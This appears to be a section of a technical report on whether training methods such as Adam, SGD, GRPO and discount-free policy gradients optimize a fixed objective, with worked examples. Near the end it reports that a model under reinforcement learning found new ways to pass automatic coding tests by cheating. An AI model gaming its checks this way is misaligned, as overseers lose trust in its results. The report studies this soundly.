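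Two parameters interact if changing one alters the slope of the loss in the other. When interacting parameters have different divisors, the Jacobian of the update field is not symmetric. For a bowl-shaped quadratic loss with at least three parameters, the field then fails even the rescaling test. This happens even though the data don't depend on the model. The previous section traced asymmetry to feedback by assuming that each step takes the steepest direction, and Adam breaks that assumption. A test for feedback in a model trained with Adam should therefore first multiply each parameter's update by its divisor.

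In practice the divisors change during training. Cohen and colleagues studied a simplified optimizer in which all parameters share one divisor. Away from the edge of stability, this optimizer follows the same path as gradient flow at a different speed. At the edge, the bouncing adjusts the step size to the largest stable value, and the smoothed path is no longer a gradient flow. They note that no quantity that always falls along this path is immediately apparent.

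Weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, changes what training minimizes. One version adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss. In the regression, λ = 0.5 moves the best line from 4 + x to about 2.67 + 0.91x. AdamW, a common choice for language models, instead shrinks the parameters directly at each step, and it was unclear whether this minimized anything. Xie and Li (2024) proved in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* that if AdamW converges when training on the full dataset, it stops at a point where every parameter lies between −1/λ and 1/λ and no small move within those limits would lower the original loss, to a first approximation. The proof assumes that the step size never increases and doesn't shrink too fast. In the regression, λ = 0.5 limits both parameters to between −2 and 2, so the answer is 2 + x. Both versions of weight decay rank candidates by the same rule throughout training.

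### Noise from small batches

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the usual method of computing each step from a small random batch of the data. If the step size stays constant, the noise from this sampling keeps the parameters moving around a region instead of settling at one point. One might expect them to spend more time where the loss is lower.

That holds only if the noise is equally strong in all directions. At the best line in the regression, every point misses by exactly 1, and the variance of the noise works out as 1 for a and 5 for b. So the noise is five times as strong in the direction in which the loss is five times as steep, and the two effects cancel. For small steps, the cloud around the best line is round, as if SGD were minimizing

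Φ(a, b) = ½(a − 4)² + ½(b − 1)²

This function ranks some lines differently than the loss does. For example, the line 4.2 + x has a lower loss (0.520) than 4 + 1.1x (0.525), but SGD is more often near the second line.

*Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles* (Chaudhari and Soatto, 2017) establishes the general result that SGD settles into the distribution that minimizes the average of a potential Φ minus a multiple of the distribution's entropy (how spread out it is). The multiple grows with the step size and shrinks with the batch size. Φ equals the loss only if the noise is equally strong in every direction. In the small image classifiers that Chaudhari and Soatto measured, the noise was confined to between 0.3 and 2 percent of the possible directions. Uneven noise can also make the parameters circulate. Near a minimum, this happens if the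 axes of the noise and the curvature don't line up. When they trained a tiny network for 100,000 passes through its data, they found slow periodic movements, as the theory predicts.

Their theorem does supply a quantity that always falls, but it measures how far the current distribution is from the final one. Like the Lyapunov functions criticized in the previous section, it depends on knowing where training ends. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, point out that Chaudhari and Soatto gave no explicit expressions for the potential or the currents. They derived both for linear regression, accounting for each parameter's velocity as well as its position, and identified several of the predicted patterns in a large image classifier. When they resumed training five networks whose performance had already converged, all five kept drifting away from where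 they had been.

Exact results remain rare. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2023) solves for the final distribution in one simple family of networks, but most rigorous work on these currents still treats SGD as a continuous process, according to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026). *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) gives a rival description, in which SGD minimizes the ordinary training loss minus a temperature times the entropy. Chaudhari and Soatto's result implies that this description would be exact only for even noise.

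The final distribution may matter little for language models, which often see each piece of text only once. *Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) compared batch sizes in such single-pass training on images and text. Small batches saved computation but did not lead to better solutions, and the results suggested that SGD takes noisy steps along roughly the path that noiseless gradient descent would follow. In any case, batch noise isn't environmental feedback, because the choice of batch does not depend on the model.

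### Many models with the same loss

Minimizing the loss perfectly may not determine the result. Suppose the regression has only one data point, (2, 5). Every line a + bx with a + 2b = 5 fits it exactly. Starting from zero, gradient descent changes b twice as fast as a and stops at 1 + 2x. Adam changes both at the same rate and, with small steps, stops at about 1.67 + 1.67x. Both lines have zero loss, but at x = 10 the first predicts 21 and the second about 18.3.

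A large network can reach low loss through many different solutions. Pascanu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that the choice of optimizer affects which kind of solution the network learns, as well as how fast it learns. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the outcome also depends on how engineers parameterize the network, since Adam can treat two parameterizations of the same function differently. Minimizing the loss therefore doesn't determine which low-loss language model training produces, and these models may behave differently on text unlike the training data.

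### When the model's own text enters the data

Now suppose that each version of a model trains only on text written by the version before. Average loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match those of the source, so no model can beat the one that wrote the text. If two models give different probabilities, each therefore has a lower average loss than the other on the text it wrote. The two models exclude each other, so no optimization principle exists.

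With unlimited text, each version would copy the last, but with limited text, chance alters the copy. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of someone who rolls a fair die ten times, gets no 2s, and reweights the die to match the results, so that a 2 can never come up again. Ten rolls of a fair die miss at least one number nearly three times out of four. If the rolling and reweighting continue, chance determines which number survives, but diversity declines predictably. On average, the chance that two rolls differ falls by a tenth with each round of ten rolls, from 0.83 at the start to about 0.10 after 20 rounds. Population geneticists use the same mathematics for genes that spread by chance.

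Something similar happens in generative models. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) summarizes experiments in which Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of model, including the language model OPT, on recursively generated data. Errors built up first, and then rare events disappeared permanently. Researchers dispute how serious this is in practice. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites later analyses that attribute the severity to strong assumptions. *Technohybridism* (2026) cites a finding by Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) that models can avoid collapse if synthetic text accumulates alongside real text instead of replacing it.

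Real text helps because the gradient of the loss averages exactly zero on fresh, unfiltered samples from the current model, so only the human text contributes to the expected step. If a fifth of the data is human text and the rest comes from the current model, the expected step is one fifth of the step on human text alone. The update field passes the gradient test, and training still descends the loss on human text, but more slowly and with more noise. Yet two models that do equally well on human text exclude each other, since each does better on a mixture that includes its own output. Comparing a model with its neighbours therefore reveals a fixed objective, but comparing distant models does not.

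To isolate the effect of the feedback loop, researchers need a control in which the data stay fixed. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), a study of social bias, trains models repeatedly on synthetic biographies and compares them with models trained repeatedly on the original human data.

### When the model helps to choose the data

Text generated by a model is seldom a fair sample of its probabilities. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes how common settings for generating text, such as a low temperature, remove rare outputs from the next training set. A temperature of one half squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model uses the first of two phrasings 60 percent of the time, and each version learns perfectly from its predecessor's output, that share rises to 69, 84 and then 96 percent. If it had started at 40 percent, it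 would have shrunk towards zero. The phrasing that takes over is simply the one that started ahead, so again there is no optimization principle.

The result is different if the current model filters human text. Suppose 60 percent of the human examples use the first phrasing, and the filter keeps each example with the probability that the current model gives to its phrasing. Each round then multiplies the odds of the first phrasing by 60/40, or 1.5, so its probability approaches 1 from any starting value above zero.

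Training follows an optimization principle here, even though the model affects its own data. If q is a phrasing's share of the human text, the logarithm of its growth in one round is ln q minus a quantity that is the same for both phrasings. This is the φ + ψ form from the previous section, with φ = ln q. But training does not minimize the engineer's loss on the unfiltered human text. That loss is lowest when the model uses the first phrasing 60 percent of the time, and the filter drives the model to use it 100 percent of the time.

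A filter that prefers examples to which the model assigns low probability can have the opposite effect, because it favors whichever phrasing is currently rare. Each phrasing can then spread when the other is common, so no function can rank them.

The filter need not depend on the current model. If it keeps each output with a fixed probability r, repeated training on the model's own filtered text favors the outputs with the highest r, and φ = ln r. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* cites a similar 2024 result that repeated retraining on data selected by a reward model can amount to optimizing for the preferences encoded in that reward model.

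## Reinforcement learning with a fixed, verifiable reward

Repeatedly training a model on those of its own outputs that pass a fixed filter is a simple form of reinforcement learning. Developers use more refined versions to teach language models mathematics and programming, with questions whose answers a program can check. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) lists three kinds of check: comparing the final answer with a known one, running the code the model wrote, and testing whether the output follows a format rule. Each check gives a reward of 1 or 0.

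The simplest of these methods have a fixed objective, even though the model generates its own training data, because the reward for any given output never changes. The algorithms developers use in practice add features that can make the objective change.

### How GRPO works

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now a standard algorithm for this kind of training. One round has five steps:

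1. Save a copy of the current policy, called the old policy.
2. Sample a group of answers to each question from the old policy.
3. Check every answer and give it a reward of 1 or 0.
4. Turn each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation.
5. Adjust the parameters so that answers with positive advantages become more probable and answers with negative advantages less so.

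Older algorithms train a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO saves memory by comparing answers to the same question instead (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Suppose that two of eight answers to a question are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If six of the eight were correct, the figures would be 0.58 and −1.73. If all eight are correct, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the training step.

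Engineers may take several steps on the same answers, during which the current policy drifts away from the old one. *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) sets out a formula that multiplies the advantage by ρ, the ratio of a token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one. Clipping limits the drift by stopping a token from contributing to the update once ρ rises above 1 + ε if its advantage is positive, or falls below 1 − ε if its advantage is negative. Many versions also subtract a penalty for straying from a reference policy, often the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

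### Why there is still a fixed objective

Leave clipping and the penalty aside for now, and consider one question. Each possible answer y has a fixed reward r(y), and the expected reward is

J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y) r(y)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The parameters determine every probability in this sum, and the rewards are constants, so J is a fixed function of the parameters. At a success rate of 0.1, nine samples in ten are wrong. At 0.9, one in ten is. The samples differ, but anyone who evaluates J at the same θ gets the same value at any point in training.

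No one can add up all possible answers, so engineers estimate the gradient of J from samples. Since ∇π = π∇log π,

∇J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y) r(y) ∇log π_θ(y)

which is the average of r(y)∇log π_θ(y) over answers that the policy itself writes. An algorithm called REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, takes its steps from this average.

The formula is the simplest case of the policy gradient theorem. The general version covers tasks with many actions:

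∇J(θ) = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a Q(s, a) ∇π_θ(a|s)

Here s is a situation (for a language model, the question and everything written so far) and a is an action, such as the next token. d(s) is the expected number of times the policy reaches s, and Q(s, a) is the expected reward after taking action a in s. Changing the policy changes which situations arise, but the formula contains no derivative of d(s). The weights d(s) matter again when engineers introduce a discount factor and then drop it from the update. The theorem requires the outside world to follow fixed rules. For example, if the model runs a program partway through an answer, θ may affect the program's output only through what the model wrote.

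Subtracting the same number from every reward leaves the expected step unchanged, because ∇log π_θ(y) averages to zero over answers sampled from the policy. The same average was zero when a model trained on unfiltered samples of its own text.

### The replicator equation

If the number subtracted is the current average reward r̄, training takes a form that biologists would recognize. For an update called the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities, each answer's log-probability grows at the rate

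d log π(y)/dt = r(y) − r̄

This is the replicator equation, the standard model of how types spread under selection. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) notes that its quantities can represent the make-up of a population, a mix of strategies or a person's beliefs. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) derives the equation from the natural gradient. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) sums it up as "Grow what is above average" and describes another derivation, from a simple learning rule that Börgers and Sarin analysed in 1997.

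The equation fits the criterion of Metz and colleagues, with φ = r(y) and ψ = −r̄. (This is this report's interpretation and does not come from the papers on GRPO.) The feedback is one-dimensional because the current policy affects each answer's growth rate only through the average reward, and it is monotone because a rise in that average lowers every answer's growth rate.

Partial credit makes the resemblance to the crowded wood clearer. Suppose a question's possible answers earn 0, ½ or 1, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The average reward is 0.2, so the answer that earns ½ becomes more likely. Later, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The same answer still earns ½, but it now becomes less likely because the policy gives the full-credit answer more often, which has raised the average to 0.75.

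Under the replicator equation with fixed rewards, the average reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the rewards, which is a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem. If rewards depend on what other players do, the average need not rise. In rock–paper–scissors, for example, the same equation produces cycles.

Most training uses the ordinary gradient, under which an output's having above-average reward only roughly predicts whether it becomes more likely. A model gives each option a raw score, or logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a simple case in which each option has its own logit. The ordinary gradient moves a logit at the rate π(r − r̄), where π is the option's probability, r is its reward and r̄ is the average reward, so the logits of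 common options move faster. Suppose that one correct answer has a probability of 0.5, another correct answer has 0.01, and 49 wrong answers have 0.01 each. The common correct answer grows at a relative rate of 0.125, while the rare correct answer shrinks at 0.115, almost as fast as the wrong ones. Expected reward still rises, because the update follows its gradient.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, find the same pattern in a simplified model of GRPO. The reward drives the total probability of wrong answers to zero, and this total follows its own equation. Which correct answer wins depends on the starting probabilities, because the one that starts with the highest probability displaces the others. An answer with zero probability at the start never appears, so the method can't reward it.

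Barzdukas and colleagues also produced this kind of selection in a real model with one billion parameters. They first trained it to answer as "Alice" or "Bob" about equally often. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse, although the same questions appeared under both labels. They then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A, and the model came to answer almost always as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on A and fell from 0.40 to zero on B.

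### Different algorithms, different objectives

Real training uses many questions, and algorithms differ in how they weigh them. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular algorithms climb a function of the form

J_h(θ) = average of h(p) over the questions

where p is the model's success rate on a question and h is some increasing function. REINFORCE has h(p) = p. Rejection sampling, which discards wrong answers and trains on the average of the correct ones, has an h close to log p. GRPO has one close to arcsin √p.

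When GRPO uses a large group, subtracting the group's average reward leaves the expected step on a question at ∇p, where p is the probability of a correct answer. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards changes the step to ∇p/√(p(1 − p)), which is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise finds that, ignoring clipping, GRPO's expected step on one question is the true gradient multiplied by a factor that depends on p.

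For a single question, the three algorithms rank policies the same way, since every h rises with p. With two questions, their rankings can differ. Policy A succeeds 99 percent of the time on the first question and 2 percent on the second, while policy B succeeds 52 percent of the time on the first and 50 percent on the second.

| Algorithm | h(p) | Total for A | Total for B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
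| REINFORCE | p | 1.01 | 1.02 | B |
| Rejection sampling | log p | −3.92 | −1.35 | B |
| GRPO | arcsin √p | 1.61 | 1.59 | A |

GRPO's objective is steep when the probability p of a correct answer is near 0 or 1, so going from 98 to 99 percent counts for more than going from 50 to 51. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore changes which policy counts as better, not just the size of the step. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any transformation h(p) to p itself, and point out that the choice would not affect the best possible policy if the model could learn to answer every question.

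Whether A or B has the higher GRPO objective also depends on the group size. Davis and Recht's exact formula, which covers groups of any size, gives B the higher objective with groups of 8 or 16 and A with groups of 32. Small groups rarely contain a success on a question with p = 0.02, or a failure on one with p = 0.99, which makes the objective less steep near p = 0 and p = 1.

GRPO also shows that a training method can have a fixed objective without having an optimization principle in the biologists' sense. Without clipping or the penalty, Mroueh's formulas imply that a round of GRPO scores an alternative policy by its gain in success on each question, divided by the old policy's standard deviation on that question. If A is the old policy, the standard deviations are about 0.10 and 0.14, and B scores −4.7 + 3.4 = −1.3. If B is the old policy, both are about 0.50, and A scores 0.94 − 0.96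 = −0.02. Each policy therefore scores worse than the other when the other is the old policy, just as driving on either side of the road is worse where everyone else drives on the other side. Small steps still follow the gradient of a fixed objective, because the weight on each question depends only on the success rate for that question.

### A test on a large language model

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses replicator-type equations to forecast training results. Reflection tested the equations on its own language model, Beam, which has about 500 billion parameters.

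The forecast for a behavior, such as needless formatting, requires two measurements before reinforcement learning starts. The first is π, the share of answers that show the behavior. The second is g, its selective advantage: how far its rewards lie above those of the alternatives, in standard deviations within a group. A few dozen groups of scored answers are enough to estimate both. If L is the log-odds of the behavior, log(π/(1 − π)), the prediction is

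dL/dt ≈ 2κη g π(1 − π)

Reflection fitted the constant κη to one completed run and reused it for the others.

In the textbook replicator equation, the log-odds change at a rate proportional to g alone. Using the ordinary gradient adds the factor π(1 − π), which also appears in the equation that Rad and colleagues derive for GRPO. This factor slows the spread of rare behaviors. With g held constant, a behavior that starts at 1 percent takes about eight times as long to reach 50 percent as one that starts at 10 percent. Without the factor, it would take about twice as long.

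A second equation forecasts the reward itself:

dR/dt = κη σ_R

where σ_R is the standard deviation of rewards within a group. Across 318 training runs, the gains that this equation predicted for the various components of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. A simpler predictor, the ceiling set by how often the starting model succeeds at least once in several tries, managed 0.46.

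That is a good result for an equation with one fitted constant, but the number of runs makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A high correlation is possible even if the predictions are consistently too large or too small. All the runs come from one company's development of one model, so they are unlikely to be independent. Many of the rewards came from AI judges instead of automatic checks. The two equations also make different predictions. If the behavior is "answers correctly", the first predicts a rise in the success rate p that is 2p(1 − p) times what the second predicts, or about one-fiftieth as large when p is 1 percent.

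The forecasts about behaviors matter more than the correlation for the question of maximization. Reflection measured g once, at the start. If a behavior's advantage had depended strongly on how common it was, as in rock–paper–scissors, that measurement would soon have misled. Reflection found that the equation correctly predicted whether an unwanted behavior would spread or shrink under different reward functions, and used such forecasts to redesign rewards. This suggests that the advantages were fairly stable, at least in direction. Selection can also act on traits that the reward does not target, as *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) discusses.

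### What preserves the objective and what breaks it

The objective stays fixed even if the checker makes random mistakes. If it passes 90 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, a model that answers correctly with probability p has an expected reward of 0.3 + 0.6p, which still rises with p. Rad and colleagues show that training improves accuracy if the checker passes correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, stalls if the rates are equal, and makes accuracy worse if wrong answers pass at a higher rate. They found the same boundary when they trained a three-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial errors in the checks. If particular wrong answers reliably pass, however, training will favor them, and the objective, though still fixed, is not the one the engineer wanted.

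A penalty with a fixed reference policy is also harmless, because the KL divergence from a fixed policy is a fixed function of the parameters. Mroueh studied idealized rounds of GRPO, each solved exactly, and proved that under mild assumptions the success rate p settles above that of the reference. If the reference succeeds 20 percent of the time and the penalty has weight β = 1, p is 75 percent after one round, then 72, then 70, and settles near 68. Although p falls after the first round, 2 arcsin √p minus the penalty rises throughout.

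*DeepSeekMath* gives an iterative version that periodically resets the reference to the current policy, so the penalized objective changes with each reset. With β = 1 again and a starting success rate of 20 percent, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective under a fixed reference has a success rate of 40 percent. If the reference is reset after each round, the success rate rises to 40, 65 and 83 percent over the first three rounds and approaches 100. Keeping the current policy incurs no penalty after a reset, so a round that is fully optimized can't lower the expected reward. The expected reward without the penalty is therefore still a Lyapunov function, even though the objective maximized in each round changes.

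Answer length causes a less obvious problem. The formula in *Learning from Own Solutions* averages over the tokens in each answer, which divides the answer's total push by its length. Apart from a factor common to all answers, a correct answer of length l gets a push of (1 − p)/l and a wrong one gets −p/l. Training therefore favors shorter answers among correct ones and longer answers among wrong ones, to degrees that depend on p. Davis and Recht's version omits this averaging.

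To see the effect, suppose that correct and wrong answers can each have length s or l. One parameter moves probability from long correct answers to short correct ones, a second from short wrong answers to long wrong ones, and a third from long wrong answers to long correct ones. With k = 1/s − 1/l, the pushes on the three parameters are proportional to

(1 − p)k, pk and 1/l

and only the third parameter changes p. The three-parameter check for rescaling gives −k², which is zero only if the lengths are equal. So no function of the parameters exists whose uphill direction this version of GRPO always follows, even with one question and a perfect checker. Dividing every answer by the same constant would avoid the problem.

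Clipping and stale data make the update depend on the old policy as well as the current one, so it is no longer a field over the current parameters alone. Clipping has no effect on the first step after sampling, when ρ = 1, so this dependence begins on later steps. Large systems increase it by generating answers while training continues. When Reflection trained Beam on coding and reasoning, a typical answer took about 12 minutes, and the tokens used in a step were on average five policy versions old. The typical KL divergence between the sampling and training policies was only 0.00022 per token, compared with 0.00009 just after a restart, so the stale data probably changed the update only slightly.

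Engineers may also choose questions by the model's current success rate on them, p. *Goldilocks RL* (2026), a method for tuning difficulty during training, shows that the size of GRPO's gradient includes a factor of √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when the model succeeds half the time. If each question's weight depends only on its own success rate, this kind of curriculum replaces h with another function, and the objective stays fixed. Scaling the weights to fill a fixed-size batch changes the speed of training but not its direction.

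The update can fail the rescaling test when success in one topic affects the weight of another. Suppose the model always practises arithmetic, practises algebra in proportion to its success at arithmetic, and practises calculus in proportion to its success at algebra. If the parameters are the three success rates, the update is F = (1, p₁, p₂). The check gives 1 + p₂, which is never zero, so F fails the test. The sum of the success rates is still a Lyapunov function, because all three rise. This would no longer be guaranteed if progress in one topic reduced success in another.

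Accuracy can collapse during reinforcement learning even when the objective is fixed. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, trained models from two families with five versions of reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward, including GRPO with and without a KL penalty. Under all five, accuracy on a competition mathematics test improved for a while, then dropped abruptly. They attribute the collapse to training that concentrates on one way of solving problems until the model has too few ways left. Following the exact gradient of expected reward in very small steps could not lower that reward, so the collapse must involve something this idealization leaves out, such as finite steps and sampling noise, or a gap between training and test questions.

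The people who run the training can change the objective as well. While training Beam for coding and reasoning, Reflection changed the mix of tasks five times and added harder programming tasks late in the run. If these changes were scheduled in advance, they would amount to a series of fixed objectives. But Reflection also used an AI judge to reject solutions that had passed the automatic tests by cheating, and updated the judge's instructions as the model found new ways to cheat. The model's behavior therefore affected how its later answers were scored, which is environmental feedback that passes through the engineers.

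## Policy gradients that leave out the discount factor

Most popular reinforcement learning algorithms take a shortcut that can leave training without a fixed objective, even if the task, the rewards and the engineers' settings never change.

### The missing factor

In a long task, an action can affect rewards hundreds of steps later, and chance events in between make the effect hard to estimate. Engineers therefore often discount future rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives k steps later by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its value.

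A policy's discounted return, J_γ, is the average over many attempts at the task of Σ γ^t R_t, where R_t is the reward at step t. The policy gradient theorem gives its gradient:

∇J_γ(θ) = average of Σ_t γ^t Q_γ(s_t, a_t) ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t)

Discounting enters this formula twice. Q_γ is the expected discounted reward that follows an action, and it discounts from the moment of the action. The outer factor γ^t discounts from the start of the attempt. Most implementations keep the first and drop the second, which leaves

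F(θ) = average of Σ_t Q_γ(s_t, a_t) ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t)

If the outer factor were kept, the policy would learn very little from the later steps of a long attempt. At γ = 0.99, step 500 would count less than 1 percent as much as the first step.

*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2020) reviewed the eight policy gradient algorithms in a popular software library, including PPO, an older relative of GRPO. All eight leave out the outer factor, and only one of the papers that introduced them acknowledged this. Two of the papers wrongly presented an expression without the factor as the gradient of the discounted return. A third, which introduced SAC, suggested that such updates maximize the average reward per step instead. According to Nota and Thomas, the work it cited had shown this only for tasks that never end, and under a special condition.

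They prove that F need not be the gradient of any function. In an October 2026 revision, they explain the limits of this result. The proof covers only the average update from complete attempts by the current policy, with exact values of Q_γ. Several of the eight algorithms also reuse old data or rescale their steps, so the proof does not establish how those algorithms behave as a whole. F is still a gradient in some tasks, such as those with only one step, where dropping the outer factor changes nothing.

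### Two choices in a row

The proof uses a task with two choices. In state 1, the policy can stop or continue to state 2, where one action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing. Let p₁ be the probability of continuing and p₂ the probability of the rewarded action. Each probability has its own parameter θ, with p = σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^−θ), so its slope is σ′(θ) = p(1 − p).

The expected reward is p₁p₂. The reward arrives one step after the start, so the discounted return is γp₁p₂. The usual update matches neither, because it gives the two choices different amounts of credit for the same reward:

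| | Credit to first choice | Credit to second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of undiscounted return | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient of discounted return | γ | γ |
| Usual update | γ | 1 |

Written out, the usual update is

F = (γσ′(θ₁)p₂, p₁σ′(θ₂))

The θ₂ component of F changes with θ₁ at the rate σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂), and the θ₁ component changes with θ₂ at γ times that rate. The rates differ by (1 − γ)σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂), which is positive whenever γ is below 1. The Jacobian of F is therefore asymmetric everywhere, so F is not the gradient of any function, even within a small region.

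Nota and Thomas stop there, but a little more algebra shows that F passes the weaker rescaling test. Substituting p(1 − p) for each slope gives

F = p₁p₂ × (γ(1 − p₁), 1 − p₂) = p₁p₂ ∇(γ ln p₁ + ln p₂)

Training always moves in the direction in which γ ln p₁ + ln p₂ rises fastest, which is also the direction in which p₁^γ p₂ rises fastest. For small steps, training therefore optimizes an objective function, p₁^γ p₂, rather than the return p₁p₂.

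The difference hardly matters if both probabilities can rise to 1, because that maximizes both functions. It matters when raising one probability lowers the other. Suppose that one parameter controls both, so that p₁ + p₂ = 1, and let γ = 0.5. The best policy sets both probabilities to ½ and has a return of 0.25. Training instead settles at p₁ = 1/3, where √p₁ × p₂ is highest, and the return is 0.222. The discounted return is also highest at ½, so training misses the best policy whether or not the return is discounted. With γ = 0.99, p₁ would settle at 0.497 and the reduction in return would be negligible.

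Longer tasks make the distortion worse. If success requires a series of correct choices, the same algebra gives a choice made k steps before the reward an exponent of γ^k. At γ = 0.99, a choice made 500 steps before the reward has an exponent of about 0.007, so training gives it almost no weight when it competes with one close to the reward.

With three parameters, even a rescaled gradient may not exist. Let the first choice lead to one of two rooms, with probabilities p₁ and 1 − p₁, and let the rewarded action have probability p₂ in the first room and p₃ in the second. The update is then

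F = (γσ′(θ₁)(p₂ − p₃), p₁σ′(θ₂), (1 − p₁)σ′(θ₃))

and the three-parameter check gives (1 − γ)σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂)σ′(θ₃), which is never zero if γ is below 1, so F fails the rescaling test. In the terms of Metz and colleagues, the feedback in the two-choice task is effectively one-dimensional for small steps, and here it is not.

The expected reward nevertheless rises throughout training in the two rooms, as long as γ is above zero, because each parameter moves in the direction that raises the reward, only faster or slower than the gradient would move it. The same argument applies to the discounted return in any task where each state has its own parameters. *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that such policies approach the best possible discounted return if the task can start in any state.

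### Training towards the worst policy

A neural network uses the same parameters in every state, and then the return can fall. Nota and Thomas show this with a task that has a single parameter, which sets the probability p of choosing action A over action B in every state. The rewards are as follows:

- At the first step, A earns 1 and B earns −1.
- At the second step, A earns −2 and B earns 2.
- At the third step, the policy receives 100 if it chose A at the second step and −100 if it chose B.

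Always choosing A earns a total of 99, and always choosing B earns −99. Nota and Thomas set γ to 0, so the discounted return is just the first reward, which is also higher for A. If the policy chooses A with probability p, its expected return is 2p − 1 with discounting and 198p − 99 without.

With γ = 0, each action gets credit only for its immediate reward. The first step pushes the parameter up by 2p(1 − p), and the second pushes it down by 4p(1 − p). The third step has no effect because both actions earn the same reward there. The total is −2p(1 − p), which is always negative, so p falls towards 0. Even with exact updates, the policy approaches the worst possible one under both measures.

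This update passes the gradient test because it is the gradient of 1 − 2p, which is exactly minus the discounted return. Training therefore maximizes the negative of the intended objective. In the two-room task, F fails both the gradient test and the rescaling test, yet the return never falls. An engineer therefore learns little from knowing that training maximizes some function unless they also know which function it is.

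A γ of 0 is extreme, and in this task any γ above 0.01 would reverse the result. But Nota and Thomas note that long tasks can produce similar failures at ordinary settings such as 0.99. For example, suppose the second choice comes 100 steps after the first and the large reward comes 500 steps after that. At γ = 0.99, always choosing A still gives the higher return, with or without discounting, but the usual update drives the policy towards B.

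This differs from the short-sightedness that discounting is known for. In another of the paper's examples, the policy can take a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 two steps later. With γ = 0.5, the later reward is worth only 0.5 at the start, so the policy learns to take the 1. That choice gives less total reward but maximizes the discounted return, so the mistake is in the engineer's choice of objective.

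### What the update leaves out

These failures have a common cause. Nota and Thomas prove that the usual update equals

F = Σ_s d(s) ∇V_γ(s)

where V_γ(s) is the expected discounted reward from state s onwards. The weight d(s) is the probability of starting in s plus (1 − γ) times the expected number of later visits to it. Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, adds that the same weights give the undiscounted return:

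J = Σ_s d(s) V_γ(s)

A change in the policy affects both the value of each state in this sum and how often each state comes up. The full gradient of J has a term for each effect, but F has only the term for value. F is therefore a myopic update that treats the mix of states as a fixed environment, although the policy largely determines that mix.

In the one-parameter task, the missing term is 200p(1 − p), because raising p makes the reward of 100 more likely and the penalty of 100 less likely. Adding it to −2p(1 − p) gives 198p(1 − p), the gradient of the total reward.

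If γ = 1, no term is missing, because the later visits have no weight and d(s) is just the probability of starting in s, which the policy can't affect. Nota proves that the missing term is at most a constant times 1 − γ, so it is small when γ is near 1. Training therefore has the usual guarantees of gradient ascent on the undiscounted return if engineers raise γ towards 1 quickly enough as they shrink the step size. Wang and colleagues prove a similar bound on the difference between the usual update and the gradient of the discounted return, after putting both on a comparable scale.

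These bounds are less reassuring for language models than they look, because the constant in Nota's bound grows with the number of states, and a language model has a state for every possible stretch of text.

### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference learning, a standard way to estimate how much reward will follow from each state, is also myopic. When the policy moves from state s to state s′ and receives a reward R, the method shifts its estimate for s towards R + γV(s′). This target includes the method's own estimate V(s′), but the update treats the target as fixed.

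Suppose that state 1 always leads to state 2, which ends the task, and that the rewards on leaving them are r₁ and r₂. The pushes on the two estimates are

r₁ + γv₂ − v₁ and r₂ − v₂

The update to v₁ depends on v₂, but the update to v₂ does not depend on v₁, so the updates are not the gradient of any function. They still converge to the correct values, with v₂ settling at r₂ and v₁ then settling at r₁ + γr₂.

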